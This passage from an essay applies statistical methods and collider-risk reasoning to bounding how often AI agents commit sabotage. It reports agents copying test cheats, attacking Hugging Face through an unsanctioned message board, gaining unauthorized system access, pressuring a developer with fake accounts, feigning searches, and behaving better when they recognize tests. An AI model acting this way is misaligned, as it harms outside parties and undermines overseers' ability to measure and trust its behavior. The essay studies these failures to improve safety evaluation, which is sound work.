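Count each task as 1 if the model commits sabotage and 0 if it doesn't. Its variance is $p(1-p)$. If two tasks from the same template have a correlation of $\rho$, their covariance is $\rho\,p(1-p)$. A template with $m$ tasks contains $m(m-1)$ ordered pairs, so the number of failures in it has a variance of

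$$m\,p(1-p)+m(m-1)\,\rho\,p(1-p)=m\,p(1-p)\,[1+(m-1)\rho]$$

Adding up the $n/m$ templates, which are independent of one another, and dividing by $n^2$ gives the variance of the measured rate:

$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat p)=\frac{p(1-p)}{n}\,[1+(m-1)\rho]$$

With $n_{\text{eff}}$ independent tasks, the variance would be $p(1-p)/n_{\text{eff}}$. The effective sample size is therefore

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

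For the developer, $n$ is 100,000 and $m$ is 100:

| Correlation within a template | Effective number of tasks | 95% upper limit if the test is clean, per million tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100,000 | 30 |
| 0.01 | 50,251 | 60 |
| 0.1 | 9,174 | 330 |
| 0.5 | 1,980 | 1,500 |
| 1 | 1,000 | 3,000 |

For rare failures, $\rho$ is roughly the probability that a second task from a template fails, given that the first one did. Even a correlation of 0.1 makes the limit eleven times higher.

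Putting the effective size into the rule of three gives a decent approximation. Suppose some templates are faulty, and the model commits sabotage in a tenth of the tasks made from them. A faulty template would almost certainly produce at least one failure in 100 tasks, so a test with no failures means that none of the 1,000 templates is faulty. By the rule of three, up to 0.3% of all possible templates could still be faulty. A tenth of that gives a limit of 300 acts per million tasks, close to the 330 in the table.

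The developer can't estimate $\rho$ from a test with no failures, because $\rho$ measures how failures cluster. The developer can instead estimate it from a more common fault, such as garbled formatting, and assume that sabotage clusters to about the same degree. A safer approach is to write more templates. With 50,000 templates and two tasks from each, a correlation of 0.1 would raise the limit only from 30 to 33 per million.

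### One cause, many failures

Clustering also affects the Poisson distribution, which assumes that events arrive one at a time. If failures come in clusters with an average size of $c$, an expected count of $\mu$ failures corresponds to only $\mu/c$ clusters. The probability of seeing none is then

$$P(0)=e^{-\mu/c}$$

and the 95% upper limit on $\mu$ rises from 3 to $3c$.

Real use is prone to such clusters because copies of one model handle all the tasks and share its flaws. For example, a certain error message might trigger sabotage by the developer's model, and about once a year a software update might make this message appear in thousands of tasks on the same day. If the model commits 3,650 acts of sabotage on each such day, the average is ten a day, or one per million tasks. Yet any given month has a 92% chance of having no sabotage. In a month without sabotage, customers would send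 300 million tasks, and the rule of three would give a limit of 0.01 per million, a hundred times below the true average. The corrected limit is about 36 per million.

Clusters also make an interval too narrow when the count isn't zero. If the developer found 20 failures in its 100,000 tasks, the ordinary two-sided 95% interval would run from 122 to 309 per million. But if all 20 failures had a single cause, the developer would have observed only one event. Assuming any other cause would also produce 20 failures, the interval would run from 5 to 1,114 per million.

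Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a real cluster of incidents. The company first searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity evaluations and found three cases in which Claude had gained unauthorized access to other people's systems. After discovering a fourth, it scanned about 481 million transcripts of many kinds and found no others as serious. That works out to 21 incidents per million transcripts for the first search and 0.008 per million for the second. Neither figure is much use as a rate, because all four incidents happened in evaluations built by the same partner, where a configuration error had connected Claude to the open internet. The rate of future incidents of this kind depends mainly on how often somebody makes such an error and what the model does then.

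### Agents that influence one another

Agents that work together can also pass on bad behavior. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) measured this in 17 preregistered experiments with six leading models and 20,111 agents. The agents worked on programming exercises that included a defective automated test. They were told not to get around the test and could report the defect instead.

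After seeing a teammate's cheat that had been accepted, 94% of agents cheated. The figure was 4% for agents who had seen only legitimate work, according to Newsroom America's *THE CAT ANOMALY #4* (2026), a news summary of the study. Rejecting the cheat gave little protection. In one experiment, 34% of agents cheated even though an AI reviewer rejected almost every improper solution. The effect also carried over to a new problem with an empty record, where the cheating rate was 70% among agents previously exposed to an accepted cheat and 32% among those whose earlier record had been empty. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbor cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

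The strength of the effect varies a lot by model and setting. Newsroom America reports that in 84 trials, Claude Opus 5.5 recognized that the test was faulty every time it encountered an accepted cheat. In *Do AI Coding Agents Cheat on Tests?*, Mawer (2026) planted an approved test hack in a code repository and ran the coding agent Claude Code on it 200 times. No run copied or removed the hack. By the rule of three, the 95% upper bound on the copying rate in that repository is about 1.5%. Vaid also planted the first cheat in most experiments, so they are better evidence of how cheating spreads than of how often it starts.

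The largest known case began in July 2026, when OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in a cybersecurity evaluation. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports what two staff members of the evaluator METR and a colleague from Redwood Research learned from the transcripts. OpenAI meant to isolate the agents, but about 1,200 of them used an unsanctioned message board to send over 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Of the 533 agents active on the board while the attack was gathering pace, over 90% quickly took part.

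Those 700 are closer to a single failure than to 700 independent ones, because the agents shared a message board and many had also been given impossible tasks by mistake. An analyst who treated them as independent would calculate a relative error of only about 4%. The agents' influence on one another may not explain all of the failures. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* points out that agents were unlikely to find the board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat, so those who found it may have been unusually easy to recruit.

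A simple model shows what influence does to a limit. If each act of sabotage leads to an average of $R$ further acts, and each of those to $R$ more, the average cluster has

$$c=1+R+R^2+\dots=\frac{1}{1-R}$$

acts. At $R=0.5$ a cluster averages two, and at $R=0.9$ it averages ten. If $R$ reaches 1, the sum has no limit and an outbreak can continue until it runs out of agents. A developer that tests agents one at a time sees only the first act in each cluster. Its clean test would limit first acts to 30 per million tasks, but with $R=0.9$ in real use, the limit on all acts would be 300 per million. Measuring $R$ requires tests in which agents can see one another's work.

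### Test tasks and real tasks

A rate also depends on the mix of tasks. Let $v_k$ be the share of test tasks of kind $k$, $w_k$ the share of real tasks of that kind, and $p_k$ the rate of sabotage in it. Then

$$p_{\text{test}}=\sum_k v_k\,p_k,\qquad p_{\text{use}}=\sum_k w_k\,p_k\le\max_k\!\left(\frac{w_k}{v_k}\right)p_{\text{test}}$$

Suppose 1% of the developer's test tasks but 5% of its customers' tasks involve managing a database. If sabotage occurs only in these tasks, the rate in use is five times the rate in the test, so the limit of 30 per million becomes 150 per million. If customers use the model for something the test doesn't cover, the ratio is infinite and the test gives no limit on the overall rate. The mix of tasks can also change after release, as new customers arrive or the developer gives the model new tools.

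Williams and colleagues try to match the mix by having the new model continue recent ChatGPT conversations, a method they call deployment simulation and found more accurate than retesting old failures. They remove identifying details and cut each conversation off after one of the user's messages. A language-model judge with fixed instructions labels each of the new model's replies, and the share it flags in each category becomes the forecast for real use. After release, they apply the same judge to the new model's actual conversations and compare the results with the forecast.

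The analysis covered about 1.3 million conversations from four releases in the GPT-5 series. Most forecasts were within a factor of two to five of the rate the judge later found in use. The largest error for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator but acts as if it had done a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the actual rate was 35.2.

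Overall, the simulation did about as well as assuming that the new model would misbehave as often as the old one, which takes much less work. The simulation was more accurate in 11 of 20 categories, but by the preregistered measure it was no better on average. It was more useful when behavior changed, and was closer in eight of the 11 categories whose rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5.

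To find out where the errors came from, Williams and colleagues also had GPT-5.4 rewrite replies in its own real conversations. The model and the mix of conversations were the same, so any difference from its actual rates had to come from the simulated environment. The environment accounted for most of the largest errors. They estimate that with a perfect environment, the worst error would have been a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. They also found that rates often varied more from week to week under one model than between one model and the next, although changes to the system prompt may explain part of this. They suggest using the most recent conversations available.

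The main study left out business customers, programming tools and conversations with attached files, where an agent could do the most damage. Simulating agents is harder because their actions depend on files and servers outside the conversation, and letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the harm the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues therefore used another language model to simulate the tools' responses in about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI's staff. When a third model had to pick the real session from a pair, it picked the simulated one 11.6% of the time. Giving the simulator the original session, a copy of the code, past tool responses and read-only network access raised this to 49.5%, about the same as guessing.

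None of this removes the need to observe enough conversations. Williams and colleagues note that a simulation of one million conversations is unlikely to include a catastrophic failure that occurs once in ten million (the chance is about 10%). If a behavior never appears in the simulation, we can put an upper limit of three per million on its rate, but we can't forecast it. They propose sampling risky conversations more heavily and then correcting for it, which is importance sampling applied to the inputs. They add that this would still miss failures that arise only from abilities the old conversations never required.

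### How often models suspect a test

These statistics assume that a system doesn't change its behavior because it recognizes a test, a concern that doesn't arise in physics. Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is or may be under test, has become common. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) summarizes the British institute's tests of unreleased models. In one test, an early version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of runs that it might be in an alignment evaluation. 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, adds that Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluator was reading its thoughts. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, June 2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the level of American ones within a few months.

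The 96% is a count of runs in which the model considered the possibility. It doesn't mean that the model was convinced, or that it acted differently. Different ways of measuring awareness give very different numbers even for one model. Williams and colleagues measured it in three ways for GPT-5.2:

| Measure | Tests of alignment | Real conversations |
|---|---|---|
| A separate copy of the model, when asked, classifies the transcript as a test | 98.9% or more | 5.38% |
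| The model's reasoning discusses how someone will oversee or score it | 62% to 76% | 0.12% |
| The model's reasoning explicitly states that this is an alignment test | 1.2% to 27% | 0.018% |

GPT-5.2 can therefore recognize almost any conventional test if someone asks, but it raises the subject much less often by itself.

Anthropic has also looked for awareness of being tested that a model doesn't express. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses the results for Mythos 5.2. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internal activity examined each transcript of an automated audit, and a judge scored the findings. In 43% of transcripts, the readouts connected awareness of a test to a concrete choice the model made, compared with 32–36% for three earlier models. cheema complains that Anthropic published almost nothing about whether this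 awareness made the choices better or worse, or by how much.

That omission matters because awareness of being tested can produce the same test results as good training. In July 2026, during an AISI cybersecurity evaluation, Claude Mythos 5 used fake accounts to pressure a real software developer into approving malicious code. Newer models behaved better in follow-up tests, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether better training or test awareness was the cause. An improvement from training should carry over to real use, but one from test awareness may not.

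### Experiments that change awareness

The direct way to test whether a model behaves differently when it believes it is being evaluated is to change that belief and measure its behavior. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) took a coding task that tempts models to cheat and added a sentence at the start saying that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behavior. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%. The result comes from a few days' work on a single task, and peralice calls it very tentative.

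In the older Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic instead suppressed patterns of internal activity associated with, for example, fake or suspicious content. According to the Longterm Wiki, the share of cases in which the model stated that it was being tested fell from 80% to between 0% and 40%, and misaligned behavior rose from 0% to between 1% and 9%. Some of that increase may have occurred because the suppression also made the model worse at noticing suspicious content, and therefore easier to mislead.

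By contrast, all six models in an OpenAI study did worse in tests than in real use. The study, *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026), compared how agents respond to warnings, restrictions and obstacles in the two settings. Telling an agent that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it the test's purpose changed its success rate substantially, raising it if the stated purpose was correct and lowering it if it was wrong. The models that most often guessed the wrong purpose also had the largest gaps between tests and real use.

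Believing that nothing is real can also make a model behave worse. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the July incident in simulation. Mythos 5 often used invalid arguments to conclude that the people it was attacking were part of the evaluation. It frequently attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to count such behavior as important evidence of misalignment, whatever the model says about being in a simulation. This seems right, because the model attacked a real person in the original incident.

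The estimated rate of dangerous behavior could therefore be too high or too low. An estimate that is too low is the greater problem for a safety claim, and a model that behaves better when it recognizes a test can produce one. The experiment with Fable 5.2 suggests that such models now exist.

### A model with two states

Let $a$ be the share of test tasks that the model recognizes as tests. It commits sabotage at a rate of $p_R$ in those and $p_U$ in the rest, so

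$$p_{\text{test}}=a\,p_R+(1-a)\,p_U$$

Assume that the model takes real tasks to be real, so that its rate in use is $p_U$. In the worst case, it never commits sabotage in a task it recognizes, and $p_R=0$. The probability of a clean test is then about $e^{-(1-a)np_U}$, and the 95% upper limit is

$$p_U\le\frac{3}{(1-a)\,n}$$

Only the unrecognized tasks count, and the table applies this rule to 100,000 clean tasks. The 43% and 96% come from the two measurements of Mythos 5.2. They are only examples, since neither shows how often the developer's model would change its behavior.

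| Share of tasks recognized | Tasks that count | 95% upper limit, per million tasks | Clean tasks needed to claim one per million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100,000 | 30 | 3.0 million |
| 43% | 57,000 | 53 | 5.3 million |
| 96% | 4,000 | 750 | 75 million |
| 100% | 0 | No limit | No number is enough |

If recognition struck tasks at random, the developer could eventually make up for it with more tests. But a model recognizes a test by its features, so the unrecognized tasks are unlikely to be typical. They might all be short edits to documents, while every long task with access to a company's servers gives itself away. Let $c$ be the share of real tasks that have an unrecognized counterpart in the test. For the remaining share, $1-c$, the test rules out nothing, and the limit on the overall rate is

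$$p_{\text{use}}\le c\,\frac{3}{(1-a)\,n}+(1-c)$$

More testing shrinks the first term but not the second. If $c$ is 90%, the limit can't fall below 10%, however many tasks are tested. Any rate below 100% for the long tasks has to come from something other than the test, even though few people would believe that the model sabotages all of them, and customers would soon notice if it did.

### Tests that are harder to recognize

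One response is to make the tests more realistic, which raises both $1-a$ and $c$. Williams and colleagues found that, by all three measures, the rate of awareness in simulated conversations was within a factor of 2.6 of the rate in real ones. The detector would then classify at most 14% of simulated conversations as tests, compared with almost all conventional tests. If the developer's model recognized 14% of its tasks as tests, the limit would rise only from 30 to 35 per million.

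Realistic tests also seem to be more useful for improving a model. OpenAI built adversarial tests from real failures of its long-running agents and found that progress on those tests led to safer behavior in deployment.

An OpenAI researcher's *Personal Statement on AI Risk* argues that models are becoming so aware of their circumstances that future experiments will reveal "almost nothing new" about how they would behave if humans didn't constrain them. The evidence so far doesn't quite justify so strong a conclusion, because GPT-5.2 could seldom tell simulated conversations from real ones. But that result comes from an older model and mostly from ordinary chat. The argument is stronger for the most dangerous situations, such as an agent gaining control of the computers it runs on, because no developer can stage them with real stakes and a capable model may know that.

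### Real use and internal states

Data from real use avoid the problem of staged tests. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* argues that developers should rely less on pre-release tests and more on gradual release and monitoring. If the developer first offered its model to customers who send 1% of the traffic, it would collect 100,000 real tasks a day. After 30 days without sabotage, it could claim a sabotage rate of at most one per million tasks for those customers, if its monitors miss nothing and failures are independent.

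The model may know that somebody is monitoring it, but this matters less than in a test because the developer can keep the same monitoring in place for as long as it offers the model. The conditions under which the developer measured the rate then continue to hold. However, the first failures harm real customers, and a month without failures is weak evidence about causes that act once a year, like the software update.

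The developer could also read the model's internal activity, sort the test tasks into recognized and unrecognized ones, and calculate the limit from the unrecognized ones alone. This requires accurate readouts. Suppose the model recognizes 96,000 of the 100,000 tasks and the readouts miss a tenth of those. The developer would mistakenly count 9,600 recognized tasks as unrecognized, add them to the 4,000 that the model didn't recognize, and calculate a limit of 220 per million, when the correct figure is 750. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists the possibility that "evaluation awareness may be more prevalent than we believe" among the limitations of its assessment.

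### Putting a size on awareness

Physicists would treat what is left as a systematic uncertainty and state its size. In the two-state model, let $s=p_R/p_U$ be the factor by which recognizing a test changes the rate of sabotage. Then

$$p_{\text{use}}=\frac{p_{\text{test}}}{1-a+as}$$

The experiments on cheating suggest values for $s$ of about 0.2 (7/34) for Fable 5.2 and about 0.93 (53/57) for Fable 5.1. If the developer's model recognizes 96% of its test tasks, the limit after 100,000 clean tasks depends on $s$ as follows.

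| Effect of recognizing a test | $s$ | 95% upper limit in use, per million tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 30 |
| As for Fable 5.1's cheating | 0.93 | 32 |
| As for Fable 5.2's cheating | 0.2 | 126 |
| The model never commits sabotage | 0 | 750 |

A developer that publishes the whole range lets readers see how much of the safety claim depends on an assumption about awareness. The range is uncertain because Fable 5.2 may have suspected a test in some runs even without the added sentence, in which case the true $s$ is below 0.2. For Sonnet 4.5, misaligned behavior rose from 0% to as much as 9%, and multiplying an observed rate of zero cannot produce 9%.

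The developer can measure the gap for common faults by comparing their rates in tests and in real use. Hsu and Arnesen write that they have begun doing this. Applying this gap to sabotage assumes that awareness of being tested affects both equally, but a model that deliberately hides its sabotage might make as many formatting errors in tests as in real use.

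## When is a claim that a catastrophic rate is acceptably small credible?

A limit on the rate of sabotage is one part of an argument that a model is safe to release. The argument also depends on judgments about the test, the monitors and how much damage one act can do, and any of these may be wrong. Particle physicists had to make a similar argument when people asked whether a new collider might destroy the Earth.

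### Could a collider destroy the Earth?

In 1999, before Brookhaven switched on its Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), the laboratory asked the physicists Jaffe, Busza, Wilczek and Sandweiss to review the disasters people had imagined. The one they discussed most involved strangelets, hypothetical lumps of matter that contain strange quarks as well as the ordinary kinds. A stable, negatively charged strangelet might attract nuclei, absorb them and keep growing until it had converted the planet. The reviewers listed four conditions this would require and gave reasons to doubt each one. They also pointed out that cosmic rays have struck the Moon, which has no atmosphere to protect it, for billions of years without destroying it.

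This is a zero-count limit with an enormous exposure. The safety group for the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) extended it in 2008. The group estimated that cosmic rays hitting the Earth had already produced the equivalent of at least 100,000 complete LHC programs. The rule of three then limits the chance of disaster in one program to 3 in 100,000, the same limit the developer gets from 100,000 clean tasks. With 6.7 billion people on the planet, that limit would still allow an expected 200,000 deaths, so the Earth's survival alone doesn't show that the risk is acceptably small. But the group also estimated that collisions throughout the visible universe had amounted to about $10^{31}$ LHC programs without destroying the stars and galaxies we observe.

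Natural collisions differ from those in a collider, just as test tasks differ from real ones. A cosmic ray usually hits something at rest, so the debris flies on at close to the speed of light, whereas two beams that meet head-on can leave debris that hardly moves. A strangelet made by a cosmic ray might break up inside the Moon, and a microscopic black hole might pass through the Earth, while the same object made in a collider could stay and grow. For strangelets, Dar, De Rújula and Heinz (1999) considered cosmic rays that collide with each other in space. If these collisions made dangerous strangelets, some would be slow enough to end up in stars and destroy them, and astronomers would see more stellar explosions than they do. For black holes, Giddings and Mangano (2008) used white dwarfs, which are dense enough to stop even fast-moving black holes and have survived for billions of years.

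Adrian Kent, a physicist at Cambridge, thought his colleagues had been too easily satisfied. In *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (2004), he multiplied their upper bounds on the risk by the number of people alive. The main bound from Dar and colleagues, 2 in 100 million, allowed an expected 120 deaths. The most conservative bound from the RHIC reviewers allowed 60,000. Kent objected to the suggestion that these bounds were reassuring by themselves. He wasn't claiming that RHIC would kill anyone, since an upper bound isn't an estimate and the reviewers relied mainly on theory. He calculated that, to be consistent with existing radiation policy, the risk should be no more than about 1 in 10 billion per year, even without counting the lives of future generations.

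Tegmark and Bostrom (2005) found a different weakness. Observers will always find that their own planet has survived, however dangerous the universe is, so the Earth's long history is poor evidence that planet-destroying disasters are rare. The Moon's survival is better evidence, because people could have noticed its absence. But some physicists had also worried about vacuum decay, a change in the state of empty space that would spread at nearly the speed of light. The survival of everything we can see is weak evidence that vacuum decay is rare, because it would destroy every observer it reached.

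Tegmark and Bostrom's solution used the Earth's age. If disasters were frequent, most observers would live on planets that formed early, before disasters had destroyed most of the places where life could arise. The Earth formed rather late, about nine billion years after the Big Bang. They derived from this an upper limit of one such natural disaster per billion years, at 99.9% confidence.

### The chance that the argument is wrong

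According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), physicists never published a probability that the LHC would produce a disastrous black hole, but Mangano mentioned one of less than $10^{-40}$ in a talk. A mistake in the reasoning behind that number is much more likely than an event with such a probability.

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, turn this into a formula. Let $X$ be the catastrophe and $A$ the proposition that the safety argument is sound. Then

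$$P(X)=P(X\mid A)\,P(A)+P(X\mid\text{not }A)\,P(\text{not }A)$$

An expert who calculates the probability of a disaster is calculating only $P(X\mid A)$. Suppose this is one in a billion, the argument has one chance in a thousand of being unsound, and an unsound argument would leave a one in a thousand chance of disaster. The result is

$$10^{-9}\times0.999+10^{-3}\times10^{-3}\approx10^{-6}$$

The real risk is then a thousand times the calculated one, and nearly all of it comes from the second term. Reducing the calculated risk to one in a trillion would barely change the real risk.

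The flaw may be in the theory, the model or the arithmetic. In 1954, American weapons designers expected their Castle Bravo bomb to yield about 6 megatons. Better arithmetic would not have corrected this estimate, because they had wrongly treated one of the bomb's ingredients, lithium-7, as inert. The bomb yielded 15 megatons and contaminated inhabited islands.

The same formula applies to the developer. Suppose it runs enough clean tasks to support a rate of one per million, but thinks there is a 5% chance that its test was unrepresentative and that the true rate is 100 per million. The probability-weighted average of the two rates is about 6 per million. The 95% confidence level doesn't cover this systematic uncertainty.

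Choosing numbers for the second term is difficult. Ord and colleagues use the retraction rate of scientific papers as a rough guide to how often arguments fail. That rate misses flawed papers that nobody retracts, but it may be too pessimistic for a safety review that hostile readers have spent years trying to refute.

The probability of disaster if the argument fails is even harder to choose. A mistake in a proof of safety isn't evidence of danger, and most mistakes leave the conclusion true. The right figure is how likely the disaster would seem to somebody who knew everything except the failed argument. If that is one in a million instead of one in a thousand, the second term falls to one in a billion and the total is two in a billion. A critic could also use the formula to block almost anything, since there is always some chance that the argument for its safety is wrong.

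*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) considers this last objection, which philosophers call Pascal's mugging: if tiny probabilities of huge disasters count, anyone can stop any project by imagining a big enough disaster. The paper replies that the objection doesn't apply to AI, because the probabilities people claim are far from tiny. It also rejects the objection that nobody has objective probabilities for AI, because engineers had no large statistical trials before the *Challenger* space shuttle exploded and had to rely on expert judgment.

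Because of these objections, the formula works better for identifying claims an argument can't support than for calculating a risk, which it does poorly. An argument with a one in a thousand chance of being unsound can't establish that a risk is as low as one in a billion, unless separate evidence shows that disaster would be very unlikely even if the argument were unsound. The best remedy is usually a second argument that doesn't share the first one's premises. For the LHC, physicists had both theoretical reasons and astronomical observations to support the claim that it was safe.

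### A billion hours without a failure

Engineers reached a similar limit with aircraft software. Aviation regulators want a catastrophic failure to occur less than once in a billion flight hours. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, showed that testing could not establish such a rate. By the rule of three, establishing it with 95% confidence would take three billion hours of testing without a failure. That is about 342,000 years, or 34 years with 10,000 computers running in parallel.

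Littlewood and Strigini, in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993), reached the same conclusion with Bayesian statistics. If all failure rates seem equally plausible beforehand and the software runs for $n$ hours without a failure, the probability that it will run for another $m$ hours without one is

$$\frac{n}{n+m}$$

With this prior, a clean record therefore gives only even odds of another clean period of the same length. The developer's 100,000 clean tasks imply a 50% chance that the next 100,000 will be clean, but only a 1% chance that a day's ten million tasks will all be clean.

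Regulators still approve such software for airliners, largely on the basis of how engineers specified, wrote and checked it, without asking for a measured failure rate. Its safety record has been very good, but that record came after approval. The approach also suits programs that people can read line by line, and nobody can yet read a large language model that way.

In RAND's *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated how far self-driving cars would have to drive to show that they are as safe as human drivers. Americans die in traffic at a rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles. Showing with 95% confidence that self-driving cars have no higher a death rate would take 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance. Estimating the cars' death rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion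 miles, or 400 years for the same fleet. If engineers change the software in the meantime, it is unclear how many of the earlier miles still count.

Waymo's cars passed 100 million miles without a human driver in 2025, but most of these miles came from a service already open to the public. Researchers could compare the rates of less serious crashes, which happen often enough to measure. An AI developer can also collect evidence from public use and from less serious incidents, but neither works as well for catastrophes, especially if a model deliberately hides what it does.

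### How much prior confidence can help

Conservative Bayesian inference partly avoids the problem of choosing a prior. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues developed it in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (2011). The assessor states one belief that she can defend instead of a whole prior distribution, and the calculation uses the most pessimistic prior consistent with that belief.

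Suppose she is confident with probability $\theta$ that the failure rate is at most $\varepsilon$, and wants to show that it is at most some higher value $p^*$. The least favorable prior puts all of $\theta$ exactly at $\varepsilon$ and everything else just above $p^*$, where a bad model has the best chance of passing. After $n$ clean tasks, her confidence in the claim is then at least

$$\frac{\theta(1-\varepsilon)^n}{\theta(1-\varepsilon)^n+(1-\theta)(1-p^*)^n}$$

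Suppose she is 90% confident, from the way the developer trained and inspected the model, that it commits at most 0.1 acts of sabotage per million tasks. To be 95% confident that the rate is at most one per million, she needs 830,000 clean tasks, compared with three million under the rule of three. But if she starts with only 50% confidence, she needs 3.3 million. The 100,000 tasks that the developer ran would raise her confidence from 90% to 90.8%.

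Almost all of the final confidence in that last case was there at the start, so the initial 90% needs justification. For conventional software, the assessor might point to a mathematical proof that the code meets its specification, but nobody has a comparable proof for a language model. The method still makes the missing evidence easy to see, because a developer who reports 95% confidence after 100,000 clean tasks must have started with nearly that much, and readers can ask what that initial confidence was based on.

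### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The nuclear, rail and offshore oil industries use them. It divides the main claim into smaller ones and provides evidence for each, so that a critic can see which part would fail if an assumption were false.

The developer's case might have these parts.

| Claim | Evidence | How it could fail |
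|---|---|---|
| The model attempts sabotage in at most 30 tasks per million | 100,000 clean tasks | The model recognizes the test |
| Monitors miss at most 40% of attempts | Staged sabotage | Real attempts are better hidden |
| At most 1% of missed attempts do irreversible damage | Backups and restricted permissions | Somebody gives an agent too much access |

Multiplying the three gives 0.12 irreversible acts per million tasks, or about one a day at ten million tasks a day. That rate is far lower than the test alone could establish, but it isn't obviously acceptable.

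This multiplication doesn't require the three parts to be independent, as long as each figure holds under the conditions set by the one before it. The 40%, for example, has to apply to the attempts the model actually makes, not just to staged ones.

Independence matters when a developer multiplies the failure rates of several safeguards. If two monitors each miss 1% of attempts and their misses have a correlation of $\rho$, the probability that both miss is

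$$0.01^2+\rho\times0.01\times0.99$$

The chance that an attempt gets past both monitors is 1 in 10,000 if their misses are uncorrelated, but about 1 in 900 if the correlation is only 0.1. To show directly that the rate is no higher than 1 in 10,000, the developer would need some 30,000 staged attempts, none of which got past both monitors. Butler and Finelli similarly argued that proving two versions of backup software fail independently takes as much testing as measuring how often they fail together.

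Programs written by separate teams don't necessarily fail independently. Knight and Leveson (1986) had 27 programs written to the same specification at two universities, then ran each on a million test cases. In 1,255 cases, more than one program failed, about ten times as many as independent failures would produce. Some inputs were hard, and different programmers made mistakes on the same ones. Two monitors built from the same language model would probably make even more of the same mistakes. A monitor that reads the model's reasoning and a rule that blocks access to the backups have less in common.

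Safety cases can also become a formality. In 2006, a British Nimrod military aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and exploded, killing all 14 people aboard. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, found the aircraft's safety case full of errors and blamed a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was safe anyway because it had flown for 30 years. The people preparing the case were documenting a conclusion they already believed, which is the experimenter's bias that blinding is meant to prevent.

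### Who sets the acceptable rate

Statistics can show whether a rate is below some threshold, but not what the threshold should be. Regulators in some older industries publish one. Physicists and computer scientists have proposed others for disasters that would affect everybody. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, has suggested that AI developers should have to show that the risk of human extinction is below 1 in 100 million per year.

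| Who proposed or set it | Event | Highest acceptable frequency |
|---|---|---|
| Aviation regulators | Catastrophic failure of an aircraft system | 1 in a billion per flight hour |
| US nuclear regulator | Damage to a reactor's core | 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year |
| British safety regulator | An industrial accident that kills 50 or more people | 1 in 5,000 per year |
| Kent | A collider destroys the Earth | 1 in 10 billion per year, or lower |
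| Russell | AI causes human extinction | 1 in 100 million per year |

Even the less strict thresholds, such as the British figure, would be demanding. If a regulator applied that figure to the developer's model, showing by observation alone that the model met it would take 15,000 years of use without such an accident. If the model commits one act of sabotage per million tasks, that is 3,650 acts a year, and each could have at most a 1 in 18 million chance of killing 50 people. No feasible test could measure that chance either. The developer would have to argue that the chance is small enough based on what the agent can reach, for example by showing that it has no connection to hospitals or power plants.

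California's law on frontier AI also uses the figure of 50 people. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The law specifies the size of the harm but not how improbable it has to be. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* adopts both this definition and the European Union's concept of systemic risk.

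For now, developers mostly decide for themselves what is acceptable. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires the company to hold back a highly capable model until it has "sufficiently minimized" the model's risks. An internal group recommends safeguards, OpenAI's leadership accepts or rejects them, and a board committee oversees the process. None of these people represents those who would bear most of the harm.

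The company can also change its own rules. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that OpenAI began to rewrite the framework after its Astra model came close to a critical threshold for cybersecurity. The new rules may well be better, and the company was also adding monitoring that requires about 20% extra computing. But physicists would be suspicious of an analyst who revised a cut after seeing an event near the boundary. A threshold is more credible if someone outside the company sets it, or if the company fixes it before knowing which models will come close.

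Collider physicists had a similar conflict of interest, since most of the LHC's safety group worked at CERN, which was building the machine. Their main safeguard against it was publishing the whole argument, so any physicist could look for mistakes. AI developers withhold parts of their safety arguments for security and commercial reasons.

### What OpenAI claims

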